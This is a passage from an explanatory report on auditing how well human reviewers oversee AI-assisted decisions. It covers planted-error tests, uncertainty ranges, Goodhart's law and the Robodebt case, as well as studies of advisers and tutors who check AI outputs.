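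If a test has to use a live case, the software should reveal the planted error as soon as the reviewer answers and before anyone acts on the decision. Someone who knows the correct answer should be ready to step in if the software fails. Urgent cases are unsuitable because even a brief delay could do harm. Invented cases take officers' time away from real ones. For example, reviewing 20 invented applications at 15 minutes each takes five hours.

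The test also deceives staff, at least briefly. An employer can tell staff in advance that there will be tests, but not when, and agree with their representatives on how it will use the results. With 20 errors spread over ten officers, each officer sees two, too few to judge anyone individually. Prompt feedback also matters for safety, because if two thirds of the errors are planted, officers may start to assume that any error they notice is a test.

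The institution should also decide before the test what it will do about a bad result. If radiologists miss most of the planted tumours, the hospital can't wait until the next annual audit to make changes. It might add a second reader or stop using the AI for those scans.

### Comparing the results and reporting the uncertainty

| What the auditor measured at the bank | Result | Plausible range |
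|---|---|---|
| Overrides that corrected an error | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |
| Errors among accepted proposals | 0 of 300 | 0% to 1% |
| Increase in agreement caused by the proposal | 9 points | 4 to 14 points |
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |

These ranges determine what the bank can claim. If its policy requires officers to catch 80 per cent of errors, the test is good evidence that they fall short, but if the policy requires only 50 per cent, the bank needs more data. The bank should also report which version of the AI it tested and what kinds of error it planted, because officers who spot a duplicated debt may still miss a forged payslip.

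A good catch rate doesn't prove that the officers improve the bank's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that overseers may cause by rejecting sound proposals.

Suppose the officers catch 60 per cent of the AI's real errors too. The AI then made 100 errors last year, of which the officers corrected 60 and missed 40. But the sample of overrides suggests that they also rejected about 240 sound proposals. If all of those rejections were mistakes, the bank made 280 wrong decisions with the officers and would have made 100 without them. The officers reduced harm overall only if an uncorrected AI error does more than four times as much harm as a mistaken override:

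60*h* > 240, so *h* > 4

Some of the 240 overrides may have been defensible, which would lower this threshold. A panel should therefore check whether the officer's alternative was reasonable, as well as whether the AI's proposal was sound.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An institution that rewards staff for looking independent may therefore end up with staff who only look independent.

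If the bank responds to its audit by requiring officers to override 5 per cent of proposals, an officer who reviews 1,000 cases with 10 errors has to make 50 overrides. Even if she finds every error, she must reject 40 sound proposals to meet the quota, and she has no good way to choose them. A minimum review time is also easy to satisfy without thinking, because an officer who has to keep each file open for ten minutes can answer emails until the time is up.

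Those predictions are based on incentives, but there is evidence that compulsory explanations can be empty. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs required prescribers to give a reason when they overrode a critical warning about a drug interaction. Amy Grizzle and colleagues reported in 2007 that 53 per cent of the responses gave no reason, and they rated only 20 per cent as clinically useful. They didn't compare these with responses from before the requirement, so the study doesn't show that compulsion made the reasons worse.

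In Australia, targets undermined review much more seriously. Between 2016 and 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme automatically matched tax and welfare records to find people it believed it had overpaid. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The targets measured output, not judgement, but they gave staff a reason to skip the checks the institution relied on. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem where productivity targets reward quick acceptance of an AI's output.

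If bonuses depend on catching planted errors, officers may learn to recognise the auditor's style. They may notice, for example, that invented applicants always have unusually tidy files. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the results separate from pay and changing the planted cases often.

### No judgement or no chance to use it

Reviewers who miss an error may have judged badly or may never have had a reasonable chance to find it. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into three conditions: the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is practical at that moment.

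An auditor can check some of these conditions without testing anyone. If a typical file has 2,500 words and an officer reads 250 words a minute, she needs ten minutes to read one. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she could read 48 files. If the bank gives her 160 a day, she can't read them all, however good her judgement is.

The auditor needs an experiment to test other conditions. For example, the auditor could give officers 15 minutes per file, instead of the usual three, for a random selection of files. If officers catch 85 per cent of planted errors in those files and 60 per cent in the rest, lack of time explains much of the problem. If the extra time makes no difference, the auditor can try providing missing documents or training.

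An officer's authority is harder to observe in a test because she may behave differently when her manager isn't involved. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A low override rate in such an office would be very weak evidence of how good the advisers' judgement was.

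Hierarchy can have a similar effect without any explicit ban. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out that teams usually oversee clinical decisions, and that junior members may hesitate to share opinions or even facts with senior ones. A junior doctor might report an AI's error in a private test but stay silent about it on the ward. The auditor should therefore test the whole team and follow what happens after someone raises an objection.

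People may also have the time and authority to intervene but pursue a different aim, which a longer review time would not change. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

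Even people with enough time and freedom may not know what to look for. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors mostly found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked, but found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments made any difference.

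The tutors also had no shared standard for a good answer. One noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. After two months, the researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions and added features to the review software. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review and discuss them with one another. They valued both changes, but remained unsure of their impact and asked for shared guidance.

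The study was small and didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show that these problems made their oversight less effective. It does show why an auditor can't assume that inconsistent comments show poor judgement. If the university hasn't decided whether the assistant should give a struggling student the answer or only a hint, two tutors can disagree without either being wrong. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't settle this. The teaching team, or whoever is responsible for the assistant, has to decide what it should do before anyone can measure how well the tutors catch its errors.
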